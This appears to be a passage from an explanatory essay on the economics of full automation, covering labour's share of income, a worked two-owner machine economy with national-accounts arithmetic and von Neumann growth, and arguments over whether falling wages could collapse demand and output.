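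### Does the share have to fall?

The assumption about spending may be the easiest to doubt. People who already own every machine-made thing they want might spend their next dollar on live concerts and other human-intrinsic goods, which buyers value partly because a person provides them.

Trammell shows how strong this effect could be with a utility function, a formula that turns the goods a person consumes into a single number for how well off that person is:

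u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services. The formula doesn't seem to assume a strong taste for human work. Any amount of machine-made goods is worth at most 10, and any amount of human services at most 1. Even the first unit of human services is worth no more than a tenth as much as the first unit of machine-made goods.

Prices depend on what one more unit is worth, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Spending on each good is its price times its quantity. If K grows while L stays at 1, because the number of people is fixed, labour's share is e^−1 ÷ (e^−1 + 10K × e^−K).

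| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Worth of one more unit of machine-made goods | Worth of one more unit of human services | Labour's share | Machine-made goods that one unit of human services buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

When K is 10, machine-made goods supply nearly all the benefit but account for only 1 per cent of spending. As with tap water, people have so much that one more unit is worth little to them. Pay rises enormously when measured in machine-made goods, and labour's share of income rises too. This result depends on how fast people tire of things, because spending on a good falls only if each doubling of its quantity cuts the worth of one more unit by more than half. In this formula, that starts at around K = 1.

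Standard growth models usually have a single product, called output, which people can either consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, labour keeps its share of income only if machines cannot be built without it. Trammell suggests modelling consumption goods and machines separately, so that robots can build robots while people still want human performers. Human work could then be scarce in consumption without slowing the growth of machines.

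### Will people pay for people?

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks that human-intrinsic goods could cover far more than concerts. In the interview with Patel, he preferred the example of a doctor. Software might take over the insurance forms, the calls to pharmacies and the diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the result and comfort them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector.

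MIT FutureTech's essay *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with Starbucks. Coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its shops, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive credited details such as handwritten notes on cups with persuading customers to stay. This is one company's judgement, made while baristas were still better than machines at hospitality, and the changes also included ceramic cups and better seats.

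An experiment that Imas described to Patel isolates the human element better. Buyers offered much more for a single art print when they believed a person, rather than AI, had made it. When they heard that 500 copies existed, they offered much less for the human print but the same for the AI print. Buyers seem to pay the premium for a connection with one artist. That would keep human work scarce, but also limit how much of it anyone could sell at a high price.

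Ben Thompson makes a broader case in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. In 1810 farming employed 81 per cent of American workers, and two centuries later it employed 1 per cent. The rest moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, including Thompson's own as a podcaster. He expects cheap AI art to make human art more desirable, and thinks people will always want to impress one another with things that no robot made. He argues that critics of inequality assume envy will survive in a world of plenty, so they should accept that the desire for human company will too.

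The history of farming shows that new wants keep appearing, but not that people will satisfy them, because the machines that replaced farm workers could not run an office or a podcast. Even if people do keep such work, one popular podcast host can serve millions of listeners. Trammell points out that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share substantial while everyone else's pay became a negligible part of GDP.

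### What else owners might want

Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it, mainly because people would have other things to spend money on. Some of these, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, raw materials and patented products, would be just as scarce as human work. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent.

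Other purchases are made to compete, and each buyer wants more than its rival has. If two companies double their spending on lawyers or advertising, neither gains on the other, but either would fall behind if it stopped. Spending on such goods may not fall as they become plentiful. If the largest army nearly always wins, military spending could take up a growing share of GDP. Spending on lawsuits might take up a shrinking share, if extra legal work made little difference once both sides had argued their case properly.

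New inventions could also keep people from tiring of machine-made goods. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia a thousand years ago predicting that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend almost everything on singers. But people found new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, although its maker was free to keep it scarce. Trammell also cites a 2023 study of the United States by the economist Joachim Hubmer. Richer households there spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of human work, but labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because firms keep finding new uses for capital.

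Patel notes that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold while the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk. But renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost more in 2026 than in 2023, because better AI models had made each chip more useful.

Some wants might never fade, such as the wish to live longer or to be richer than anyone else. Even a weak want like this could undo the result in Trammell's formula. The last column of the table below adds a use for machines that is always worth 0.01 per unit, a thousandth of the value of the first machine-made good. The column before it adds ten other goods, each as scarce and as well liked as human services, and the income from these goods goes to owners.

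| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour's share, original formula | With ten other scarce goods | With one want that never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 8% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 79% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9% | 27% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9% | 4% |

Trammell argues that not everyone needs to have such wants. He expects people who never tire of capital to save more than others and end up with most of the wealth, so the economy would eventually produce what they wanted. Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past wanted admiration and built libraries, and that few people want wealth for its own sake. But he accepted that if wealth became sufficiently concentrated, a couple of people who do might be enough. Trammell believes that such people have always existed, but that heirs and charitable foundations spent their fortunes before they could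 take over the economy.

None of these wants would by itself make human work less valuable to the people who buy it. Competition for people's time could. Trammell changes the formula so that L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human services, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Suppose K is 5. If N is 0.5, an hour with a human performer is worth 1 and an hour with the machines about 0.5, so people choose the performer. If N is 2, an hour with the machines is worth 1.99, and nobody would go to the concert even if the tickets were free. Many people already wouldn't watch most films even for free. Labour's share and pay would then both fall to zero for anyone whose only advantage was being human, however much GDP grew.

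Imas's doctor might avoid this, because a few minutes of human comfort add to the machine's diagnosis without replacing anything better. Nobody knows how many jobs are like that. Imas proposes asking customers what they would pay for a fully automated service and what they would pay for the same service with a person doing one task, but he says economists have yet to collect the data.

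## How can GDP grow if two owners trade only with each other?

If wages fell to zero, only the owners of machines, land and other property would have an income of their own. They could sell things to one another, but it isn't obvious that such an economy could grow.

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes an extreme version. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Later an automated fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Alexander thought such an economy would have "all the signs of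 economic growth we have today" but no point.

To show how two companies might trade only with each other, he imagined one that buys steel and makes mining robots, and another that buys mining robots and makes steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. In *21 lessons for the 21st century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses almost the same pair, a mining corporation and a robotics corporation, to suggest that an economy might not need people even as consumers.

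Alexander doubted that anyone would build such a loop on purpose. He reasoned that the first companies sold to people and later ones sold to those companies, so every company should indirectly serve some human want. He also expected people to remain the "stockholders of last resort". He worried more about drift. With a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a customer, each straying slightly from what the layer below it wanted, the mine might end up serving nobody.

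Whether a loop of trade serves anyone is a separate question from whether it adds to GDP. An example with two human owners is enough to answer the second question.

### The accounts of a two-owner economy

Suppose a country has 1,000 people. Two of them, A and B, each own half of the country's machines, which are worth $1,000m in total. Machines do all the work, so the other 998 people earn nothing.

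A's machines dig ore and turn it into $100m of steel a year, which A sells to B. B's machines use the steel to make $160m of robots and $40m of household goods, meaning everything people consume, including food. A spends the $100m from the steel on $80m of robots and $20m of household goods. B keeps the other $80m of robots and $20m of household goods.

| Owner | Output | Materials bought in | Value added | Wages | Profits |
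|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | $0 | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| B | $200m | $100m | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| Total | $300m | $100m | $200m | $0 | $200m |

By the production approach, GDP is the sum of the two amounts of value added, or $200m. By the income approach, it is $0 of wages plus $200m of profits. By the spending approach, it is $160m of investment in robots plus $40m of consumption, which also comes to $200m. The steel is not counted separately because B uses it up in making the other goods.

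Half of that final output is never sold. Statisticians still count it, because the robots B builds for its own factory are investment, and the household goods B makes and consumes are included as production for own use. B pays A $100m for steel, and A spends the same $100m on B's robots and household goods. They could use the same banknotes every year, or swap the goods without money.

GDP per head is $200m divided by 1,000, or $200,000. Labour's share is zero, so average pay is zero. Unless the other 998 people can get food from outside this economy, they depend on whatever A and B give them from the $40m of household goods. Those gifts are transfers, so GDP stays at $200m.

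### How the machines multiply

If the machines lose 11 per cent of their value to wear each year, depreciation is $110m and net domestic product is $90m. The owners consume $40m of that. The remaining $50m is net investment, which is the $160m of new robots minus the $110m of depreciation.

The machines are therefore worth $1,050m at the start of the following year. If each dollar of machines still produces 20 cents of output, GDP is $210m, which is 5 per cent more. A now makes $105m of steel, and B makes $168m of robots and $42m of household goods. Everything has grown in the same proportion, so the pattern can repeat the next year. GDP doubles in about 14 years and is 11 times its original size after 50 years, while wages remain zero.

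The growth rate follows from three numbers:

growth rate = saving rate × output per dollar of machines − depreciation rate

The saving rate here is the fraction of GDP that the owners spend on new machines. They save 80 per cent of GDP, and GDP is 20 cents per dollar of machines, so each dollar of existing machines pays for 16 cents of new ones. Wear takes away 11 cents, which leaves 5:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.11 = 0.05

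The owners could choose to consume more or less than $40m. The table assumes that B's factory can switch freely between household goods and robots.

| Household goods | New robots | GDP this year | Net domestic product | Growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200m | $200m | $90m | 9% |
| $40m | $160m | $200m | $90m | 5% |
| $90m | $110m | $200m | $90m | 0% |
| $200m | $0 | $200m | $90m | −11% |

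This year's GDP is the same in every row because a dollar of robots counts as much as a dollar of household goods. The split between the two affects GDP only in later years. Growth is fastest when the owners consume nothing, but they must consume something to live, so 9 per cent is an upper limit.

The calculation depends on each new machine being as productive as the last, which wouldn't be true in an economy that needs workers. In Barnett's formula, with the exponents used earlier (0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital) and a fixed number of workers, each additional machine leaves fewer workers per machine, so output per dollar of machines falls. When it has dropped from 20 cents to about 14, an 80 per cent saving rate pays only for replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops with GDP 28 per cent higher than at the start.

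In the two-owner economy, robots run the new machines, so a shortage of workers never slows growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production until machines can reproduce themselves is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if machines do no research and technology does not improve.

### What the steel sale contributes

This growth does not depend on the trade between A and B. If they merged their businesses, the steel would pass from one part of a single company to another, so there would be no sale to record. Total output in the first table would fall from $300m to $200m, because the steel would no longer be listed separately. GDP would stay at $200m, since the merged company would still produce $160m of robots and $40m of household goods and buy nothing from outside. With the same saving, GDP would still grow by 5 per cent a year.

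Splitting the businesses would not change GDP either, because it would only add intermediate sales, which GDP excludes, as it did the wheat and flour in the bread economy. A and B also could not raise GDP by selling the same old robot back and forth, because sales of existing assets do not count.

Trade can raise GDP when it lets each owner specialise and produce more. A merged company could organise its work the same way, so the gain comes from how the machines are used. But after a merger, statisticians would have no sale prices to use, so they would have to estimate the value of the robots, much as they estimate rent for homeowners.

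A loop can also have a large GDP while not growing and producing nothing for people to consume. Suppose A and B consume nothing and build $200m of robots a year, but machines lose 20 per cent of their value each year instead of 11. All the new robots replace worn-out ones, so GDP is $200m every year but net domestic product is zero. If machines lost 25 per cent a year, GDP would still be $200m in the first year, but the economy would be shrinking by 5 per cent annually.

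Even that $200m depends on an accounting rule. National accountants treat equipment as investment only if it lasts more than a year. If the robots in a self-replacing loop wore out within a few months, statisticians would class them as materials, like the steel, and GDP would be zero, although the loop would be just as active and just as useless as before.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy of this kind can grow, and at what prices, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). He first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. It lists production processes, each using up certain amounts of some goods and yielding certain amounts of others a period later. The unknowns are how much firms use each process, how fast the whole economy grows, the price of each good and the interest rate.

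Two conditions determine the answer. First, the economy can't use more of a good than it has produced, and any good left over has a price of zero. Second, no process earns more than the rate of interest, because competition removes any extra profit, and firms abandon any process that earns less.

Alexander's two companies can illustrate this. Suppose a mining robot digs ore and smelts it into 12.1 tonnes of steel in a year, then wears out, and the robot company needs 10 tonnes of steel and a year to build each robot. The economy starts with 100 robots and 1,100 tonnes of steel.

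| Start of year | Robots | Steel (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 121 | 1,331 |

The steel company uses the 100 robots to produce the 1,210 tonnes, and the robot company turns the 1,100 tonnes into the 110 robots. The stocks of steel and robots therefore both grow by 10 per cent a year. The price that keeps both companies in business is 11 tonnes of steel per robot. The steel company buys a robot for 11 tonnes and gets 12.1 tonnes from it, and the robot company uses 10 tonnes to make a robot worth 11, so each earns a return of 10 per cent.

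Von Neumann proved that the interest rate always equals the growth rate in his model, and that no other way of using the same processes would give faster steady growth. The two-owner economy fits this result. Its machines earn $90m a year after allowing for wear, a return of 9 per cent, and the economy also grows by 9 per cent a year if the owners consume nothing.

He also allowed for processes too unproductive to sustain themselves. If a robot dug only 8.1 tonnes before it wore out, the two companies would shrink by 10 per cent a year however they traded. An accidental loop of the sort Alexander feared could keep growing only if its machines produced more than they used up.

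Von Neumann reached his result by assuming away the usual obstacles to growth. In his model, doubling all inputs doubles all outputs, natural resources never run short, and owners reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, quote a description of such owners as "mere investing machines". They trace the assumption about resources to classical economists such as David Ricardo, who wrote in 1814 that profits would never fall if each addition to capital could come with a piece of fertile land.

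Wages are not zero in von Neumann's model. As Kurz and Salvadori explain, he counted workers' necessities as an input to production, like raw materials. He also assumed that firms could always hire more workers for a wage that covered those necessities. The rule that a surplus good has a price of zero did not apply to labour, so workers received their necessities even when many others were looking for jobs.

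Full automation would change this by adding processes that need no workers. Suppose a human miner can also produce 12.1 tonnes of steel a year, and that the miner's food, clothes and shelter cost 12 tonnes. Hiring the miner gives the steel company a return of less than 1 per cent, while a robot gives 10 per cent, so the company uses robots and hires nobody. It would hire a miner for 11 tonnes, the cost of a robot, but that would not cover the miner's necessities. Human mining would disappear, even though miners produce more than they consume.

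### An estimate for a real economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis revised in May 2026, estimates von Neumann's growth rate from American data. It uses official tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. The calculation assumes that machines replace all workers, technology otherwise stays the same, and owners reinvest all output.

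If the replacement workers were free and factories ran as they do now, the economy would double every 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and computers raises the doubling time only to 1.2 years, assuming robot bodies at $30,000 each and a central estimate of the computing power needed. If the robots cost ten times as much and each worker took ten times as much computing power to replace, it would be 2.1 years.

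These rates are far above the 9 per cent in the two-owner economy because, according to the analysis, machines are much more productive than assumed in the example. An economy that reinvests everything and grows this fast must get roughly 60 cents of output a year, after wear, from each dollar of machines, compared with 9 cents in the two-owner economy.

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction and machinery would rise from about 6 per cent of output to 37 per cent, and metals would also expand several times over. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 per cent, and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Most of the activity would be making buildings and equipment for other industries, so a self-reproducing economy would need hundreds of kinds of business, rather than Alexander's two companies.

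The 1.1-year doubling time assumes that factories keep their present working hours. If every plant could run day and night, it would fall to six months. At present hours, costlier mining and energy, construction delays and a plausible amount of consumption would lengthen it to about three years. Better technology would shorten it again. The United States could not reach this pace at once, because much of its economy supplies services and consumer goods, and the author finds that rearranging it would take several years. The two-owner economy is unrealistic in this respect, because B's factory can switch from household goods to robots overnight.

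The analysis also suggests that rivalry could hold consumption down. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by saving everything, then after two years a country that did so would have twice the output of one that saved half.

The same thing could happen between A and B. Suppose A consumes nothing and B takes all $40m of household goods. GDP is still $200m and the economy still grows by 5 per cent in the first year, but A's stock of machines grows by 9 per cent a year and B's by only 1 per cent. After 50 years A owns 98 per cent of the machines, the economy is growing by nearly 9 per cent a year, and household goods are less than 1 per cent of GDP. Over time the growth rate comes to depend on the owner who saves most, provided there is always something worth investing in.

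### Who owns the ore?

The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by FEE, a free-market educational foundation. The first of two opening objections, which he called quibbles, was that steel and robots could not keep reproducing each other forever without losses, because that would violate the laws of thermodynamics. This would be a serious objection to a sealed loop, but a mine takes in new ore and energy. The loop could stop when those ran short, but that is a physical limit rather than a contradiction in the idea.

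His second quibble was that both companies could survive only if a unit of steel always had the same market value as a robot. He thought this would imply a return of zero, which is hard to reconcile with positive interest rates. But in von Neumann's model, the return is zero only if the loop produces just enough to replace its inputs. In the example with 12.1 tonnes, the price of a robot never changes, and both companies still earn 10 per cent because each year's inputs yield a larger output.

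Murphy's main objection was about who owns the ore the loop needs. Alexander had assumed that either nobody did or the two companies did. If people own the raw materials, Murphy argued, machines can't multiply without the owners' permission, and a machine-run company can get materials only by supplying something the owners want. He added that all prices ultimately depend on customers. Land that grows grapes is expensive because people will pay for wine, and the value of steel should likewise depend on what somebody finally wants from it.

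This is a good reply to the idea that an economy could escape human control by accident, but it does not rule out the two-owner economy, where A owns the ore and chooses to use it. Murphy's argument about customers also allows for such an economy, since it does not require many owners. He prefers "customers" to "consumers" because charities and religious bodies buy things for purposes other than their own consumption. An owner who wants more robots for their own sake would be a customer in this sense, and the price of steel would reflect that want.

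Suppose the 998 owned the ore, and A had to pay them $25m a year for the right to dig it. Each of them would receive about $25,000 a year, and suppose they spent it all on household goods. GDP would still be $200m, because the payment only shifts part of A's profit to the 998, and wages would still be zero. If A and B went on consuming $20m each, B's factory would now make $65m of household goods and $135m of robots, and the economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 5.

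People can also sell what they own. In the comments on a blog post about Murphy's article *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reader asked what would stop very efficient robots from earning enough to buy all the land and raw materials. Murphy answered that somebody would first have to deliberately free the robots to act for themselves. The reader replied that one group could lawfully buy all the land while another used up its capital and came to live on charity. Murphy's answer concerns how such a process would start. The reader's point is that secure property rights do not determine who ends up owning things.

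*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers what might happen if AI systems did own capital.

The 2026 paper suggests that people and AI systems could accumulate capital side by side, as long as the AI systems respected human property. The human part of the economy would be comparatively stagnant, and its share of the total would shrink towards zero. Inequality among people might still fall after an initial rise.

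Suppose AI systems own A's and B's machines in the two-owner economy, and the other 998 people keep some land and workshops and earn $20,000 each by working for one another. Their output adds about $20m to GDP, bringing it to $220m. If their output never grows while the machine economy grows by 5 per cent a year, their share of GDP falls from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent after 50 years. By then GDP is more than ten times as large, and each of them still earns $20,000.

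## Would output collapse if most people could not buy it?

In the two-owner economy, A and B buy everything their machines make, because they always want more machines. Real owners might want less. If they already had all they wanted and the other 998 people had no money, much of the machinery might stand idle, and GDP would fall along with wages.

Martin Ford, who writes books about automation, argued in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013) that workers are also customers. He was answering the economist Paul Krugman, who had written that society could grow ever richer while all the gains went to whoever owned the robots. Ford pointed out that a robot in a car factory uses energy and spare parts but never buys a car, and that the factory will switch it off if nobody buys the cars. Companies buy things too, but only to make other things, so he thought every chain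 of purchases had to end with a person or a government that wanted the product for itself. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. Ford doubted that a mass-market economy could thrive, or that investors would back new ideas, if most households lost their pay. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a similar argument in *Who Owns the Future?*.

Ford defines "final demand" more narrowly than statisticians do, since they count a firm's new robots as final goods. But most firms buy robots to make something they can sell, and they will stop buying them if they expect no sales. An economy without wage earners therefore needs owners who consume a great deal, or who want robots for some other reason.

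Firms could not easily prevent a collapse even if they all saw it coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a sector whose workers spend part of their pay on the sector's own products, so each layoff reduces the sector's sales. Suppose ten equal firms share the market, and one replaces a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $40,000. The worker then spends $20,000 less on the sector's products. The firm loses only $2,000 in sales and gains $8,000 overall, while its rivals lose $18,000. If every firm does the same, they are all worse off, unless the owners spend enough of the money saved on the sector's products.

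### An island of fish and coconuts

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the argument with a parable that the economist Tom Cunningham suggested to him. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. The owners supply the nets and ladders. The workers fish, pick coconuts and spend all their wages on food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

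On an island that produces fish and coconuts, someone invents nets that catch fish on their own. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish becomes cheap, and the workers may even end up better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no other jobs to move to. They earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want a total of 200 fish and coconuts a day, so the island produces 200, although its machines could supply 10,000. If there were 100 workers who each ate five fish and five coconuts a day, output has fallen from 1,200.

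The parable leaves out some things the workers could do. If they can still reach the trees, they can pick coconuts for themselves, which would count towards GDP. An owner with idle harvesters would also gain by swapping a few coconuts for almost anything a worker could offer, such as a haircut or a song. Output falls all the way to 200 only if the owners control the trees and the sea and want nothing that the workers can do. Under full automation, machines would also make the harvesters, so that work would not provide the wages that one reader of the essay expected.

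### When labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 5

Imas then builds a model to see how large the effect could be. It depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption. He sets this at 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Households also make some purchases whatever their income, which he calls baseline consumption and sets at 38. Labour starts with 60 per cent of income, so out of each extra dollar that the economy earns, households spend 62 cents:

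0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62

In this model firms produce only what households buy. Output therefore equals baseline consumption plus 62 per cent of output, which is true only when output is 100:

output = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Advanced AI then cuts labour's share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Lower prices raise baseline consumption only to about 40, because people already have most of what they want. Owners now receive nearly all income, and they spend little of it:

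0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

output = 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

Output nearly halves, although the economy could produce far more than before.

Most forecasts of an AI boom assume that an economy produces as much as it can. On that assumption, if an industry's labour costs come to 10 per cent of GDP and AI removes them, GDP rises by about 10 per cent. In Imas's model, by contrast, demand sets output, so firms leave machines idle when they cannot sell what the machines would make.

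The model also has no investment. Owners may try to save 80 cents of each extra dollar, but nobody borrows that money to build anything, so their saving reduces other people's sales and incomes. Both fall until total spending matches total income again, at 52.

The result is sensitive to how close people are to consuming all they want. The table keeps Imas's propensities to consume and changes only baseline consumption after automation.

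| Baseline consumption after automation | Output if labour's share falls to 5% | Labour share below which output drops under 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 50 | 60% |
| 40 | 52 | 57% |
| 50 | 65 | 43% |
| 60 | 78 | 29% |
| 80 | 105 | none |

If cheaper goods barely raise baseline demand, as in his example, even a small fall in labour's share reduces output. If they raise it to 80, slightly more than double, output does not fall however little workers earn. People without wages could pay for that baseline only from savings, credit or transfers, and the model does not specify which.

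### If the savings can become investment

Imas next lets firms invest. Output before automation is again 100, of which 15 is investment. His figures fit a baseline consumption of 23, with the other 62 being spending out of income. After automation, households would spend only 23.5 out of an income of 100. Adding the baseline brings consumption to 46.5, so investment would have to rise from 15 to 53.5 to keep output at 100.

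Lower interest rates could encourage that much investment, because they make borrowing cheaper and saving less attractive. But savers can hold cash, which pays zero, so rates cannot fall far below zero. If the rate needed to keep the economy at full capacity is lower than that, output drops instead. With investment still at 15 per cent of output, it falls to:

23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 37

Weak sales then discourage investment, the stock of machines shrinks by a similar proportion, and the economy stays poor despite having technology that could have made it rich.

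Imas thinks investing more than half of output is unrealistic unless many more profitable opportunities appear, but full automation might create them. In the two-owner economy, the owners invest 80 per cent of GDP every year. Robots run the new machines, so returns don't fall. His figure of 15 per cent applies to an economy where each new machine needs a worker.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) gives an example in which automation lowers or raises output depending on how the central bank sets interest rates. Automation raises the share of income that goes to capital from 40 to 43 per cent. Workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists save more as they get richer because they value wealth in itself. If the central bank keeps the interest rate, after inflation, unchanged, capital's total income stays at 40. Since that is now 43 per cent of output, output falls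 from 100 to 40 ÷ 0.43, or 93, and total pay falls from 60 to 53. If the bank instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises to 110 and total pay to about 63.

Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, but they find two obstacles to avoiding one. At first, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, and because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, this happens through higher prices. Later, as workers' spending weakens, the interest rate needed for full employment may drop below zero. Their example is mild, but if capital's share rose to 95 per cent and the interest rate never moved, the same formula would put output at 42, between Imas's two figures.

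### "Ghost GDP"

The objection reached a much wider public in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario rather than a prediction. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. A product manager on $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Output and productivity boom at first, but by 2027 the economy is in recession. A year later unemployment is 10.2 per cent and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent. Commentators in the story speak of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

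Share prices fell the following Monday, and some commentators partly blamed the memo. Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is someone's income. If a computing cluster in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan, its owner earns the revenue. Someone buys the output, or it goes into inventories.

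In one of the memo's examples, a company that spent $100m a year on employees and $5m on AI now spends $70m and $20m. Suppose its sales of services stay at $120m a year and its AI supplier buys nothing from anyone else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | $100m | $70m |
| Company's profit | $15m | $30m |
| AI supplier's income | $5m | $20m |
| Contribution to GDP | $120m | $120m |

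The employees have lost $30m, the company's owners have gained $15m and the AI supplier has gained $15m. Total income is the same.

Albrecht adds that the memo is inconsistent about spending. Its argument requires consumers to stop buying while GDP grows, which is possible only if investment rises, and the memo does describe technology firms spending $150bn to $200bn a quarter on data centres. He also rejects the claim that nothing would slow the spiral, since falling prices lead people to buy more.

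The accounting identity rules out "ghost GDP" but not a slump. In Imas's model, spending equals income when output is 100 and also when it is 52. Because the identity holds at every level of output, it can't be used to predict which level an economy will reach. To rule out a slump, Albrecht needs his other argument, that prices and interest rates adjust quickly enough to keep demand up.

The memo still makes a sound point about who receives the income, describing output as "no longer routing through households" on its way back to firms. Money that used to reach millions of people who spend nearly all of it goes to fewer people, who may spend a smaller share. Governments that rely on income and payroll taxes also collect less. In the memo's scenario, American federal receipts run 12 per cent below projections just as more people need help.

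Krugman also argued, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, that total demand would hold up. He expected people who lost income to spend less, but thought lower prices would let everyone else spend more. The one exception he saw was if the losers were deep in debt, when they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Citrini's memo describes something close to this, in which well-paid borrowers can no longer afford their mortgages, but Krugman saw no evidence of it.

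In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen expects AI to offer so many remarkable things to buy that people will not leave their money unspent. Falling prices would also make savings worth more. If prices fell by 30 per cent, $10,000 in the bank would buy what $14,300 buys now, though this would not help people without savings. He also argues that AI's owners could not earn billions unless prices were low enough for most people to buy a lot. This is reasonable while AI companies sell to the mass market, but A and B get all their revenue from each other.

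### A fall in GDP with no shortage of customers

Automation could also reduce GDP because people stop working. Casey Barkan, a physicist, first showed this in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) for an economy with one firm, which is the only employer and seller. The firm can run its machines with workers or run them alone, using a new method that improves every year. At some point it dismisses everyone. With Barkan's illustrative numbers, it gives up about 36 of its 96 units of output but saves 44 units of wages, so its profit rises while GDP falls by more than a third.

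Barkan later found that automation can also reduce output when many firms compete. As automated production improves, capital moves out of workplaces that use people, and wages fall, as in Trammell's example of factories and workshops. Some workers then cut their hours, and below a certain wage nobody works at all. When automation has only just become worthwhile, a machine produces barely more on its own than it did with a worker, so the economy gains little from the switch and loses the output of the people who stop working.

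In the table's example, people start out working half the hours they could, and labour and capital each receive half of income. The first column is what a unit of capital produces on its own, compared with what it earned before automation.

| Output of a unit of capital alone | Wage | Hours worked | Total pay | Capital income | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 75 | 30 | 62.5 | 92.5 |
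| 1.5 | 67 | 50 | 17 | 75 | 92 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

GDP falls by about 8 per cent, which Barkan notes is twice the drop in the American recession of 2008. It then recovers and keeps growing after the last worker has left. With other starting values, the fall is larger and lasts until nobody works.

The fall in GDP depends heavily on the model's fixed capital stock. In the 1.5 row, 11 per cent more capital would bring GDP back to 100. Owners would have good reason to add it, because each unit now earns 50 per cent more than before, so a long fall would require automation to improve faster than they can add capital. Firms sell everything they make and no machine stands idle, so a lack of customers doesn't cause the fall. Part of it comes from people working less, and GDP doesn't count the time they keep for themselves.

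### What the owners do with the money

Ford and his critics disagree mainly about what owners would do with income they do not spend on today's goods. Owners could invest it or buy new kinds of goods, and output need not fall in either case. If they did neither, and interest rates could not fall far enough to change their minds, Ford's argument would hold.

Imas thinks a fall in GDP is unlikely, though he expects weak demand to slow growth. His first reason is that people would keep some kinds of work for a long time, which amounts to saying full automation is far off. He also expects governments to respond before GDP shrinks, for example with a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. Finally, he suggests the owners might buy new products, such as treatments that extend life, or invest in the firms that develop them.

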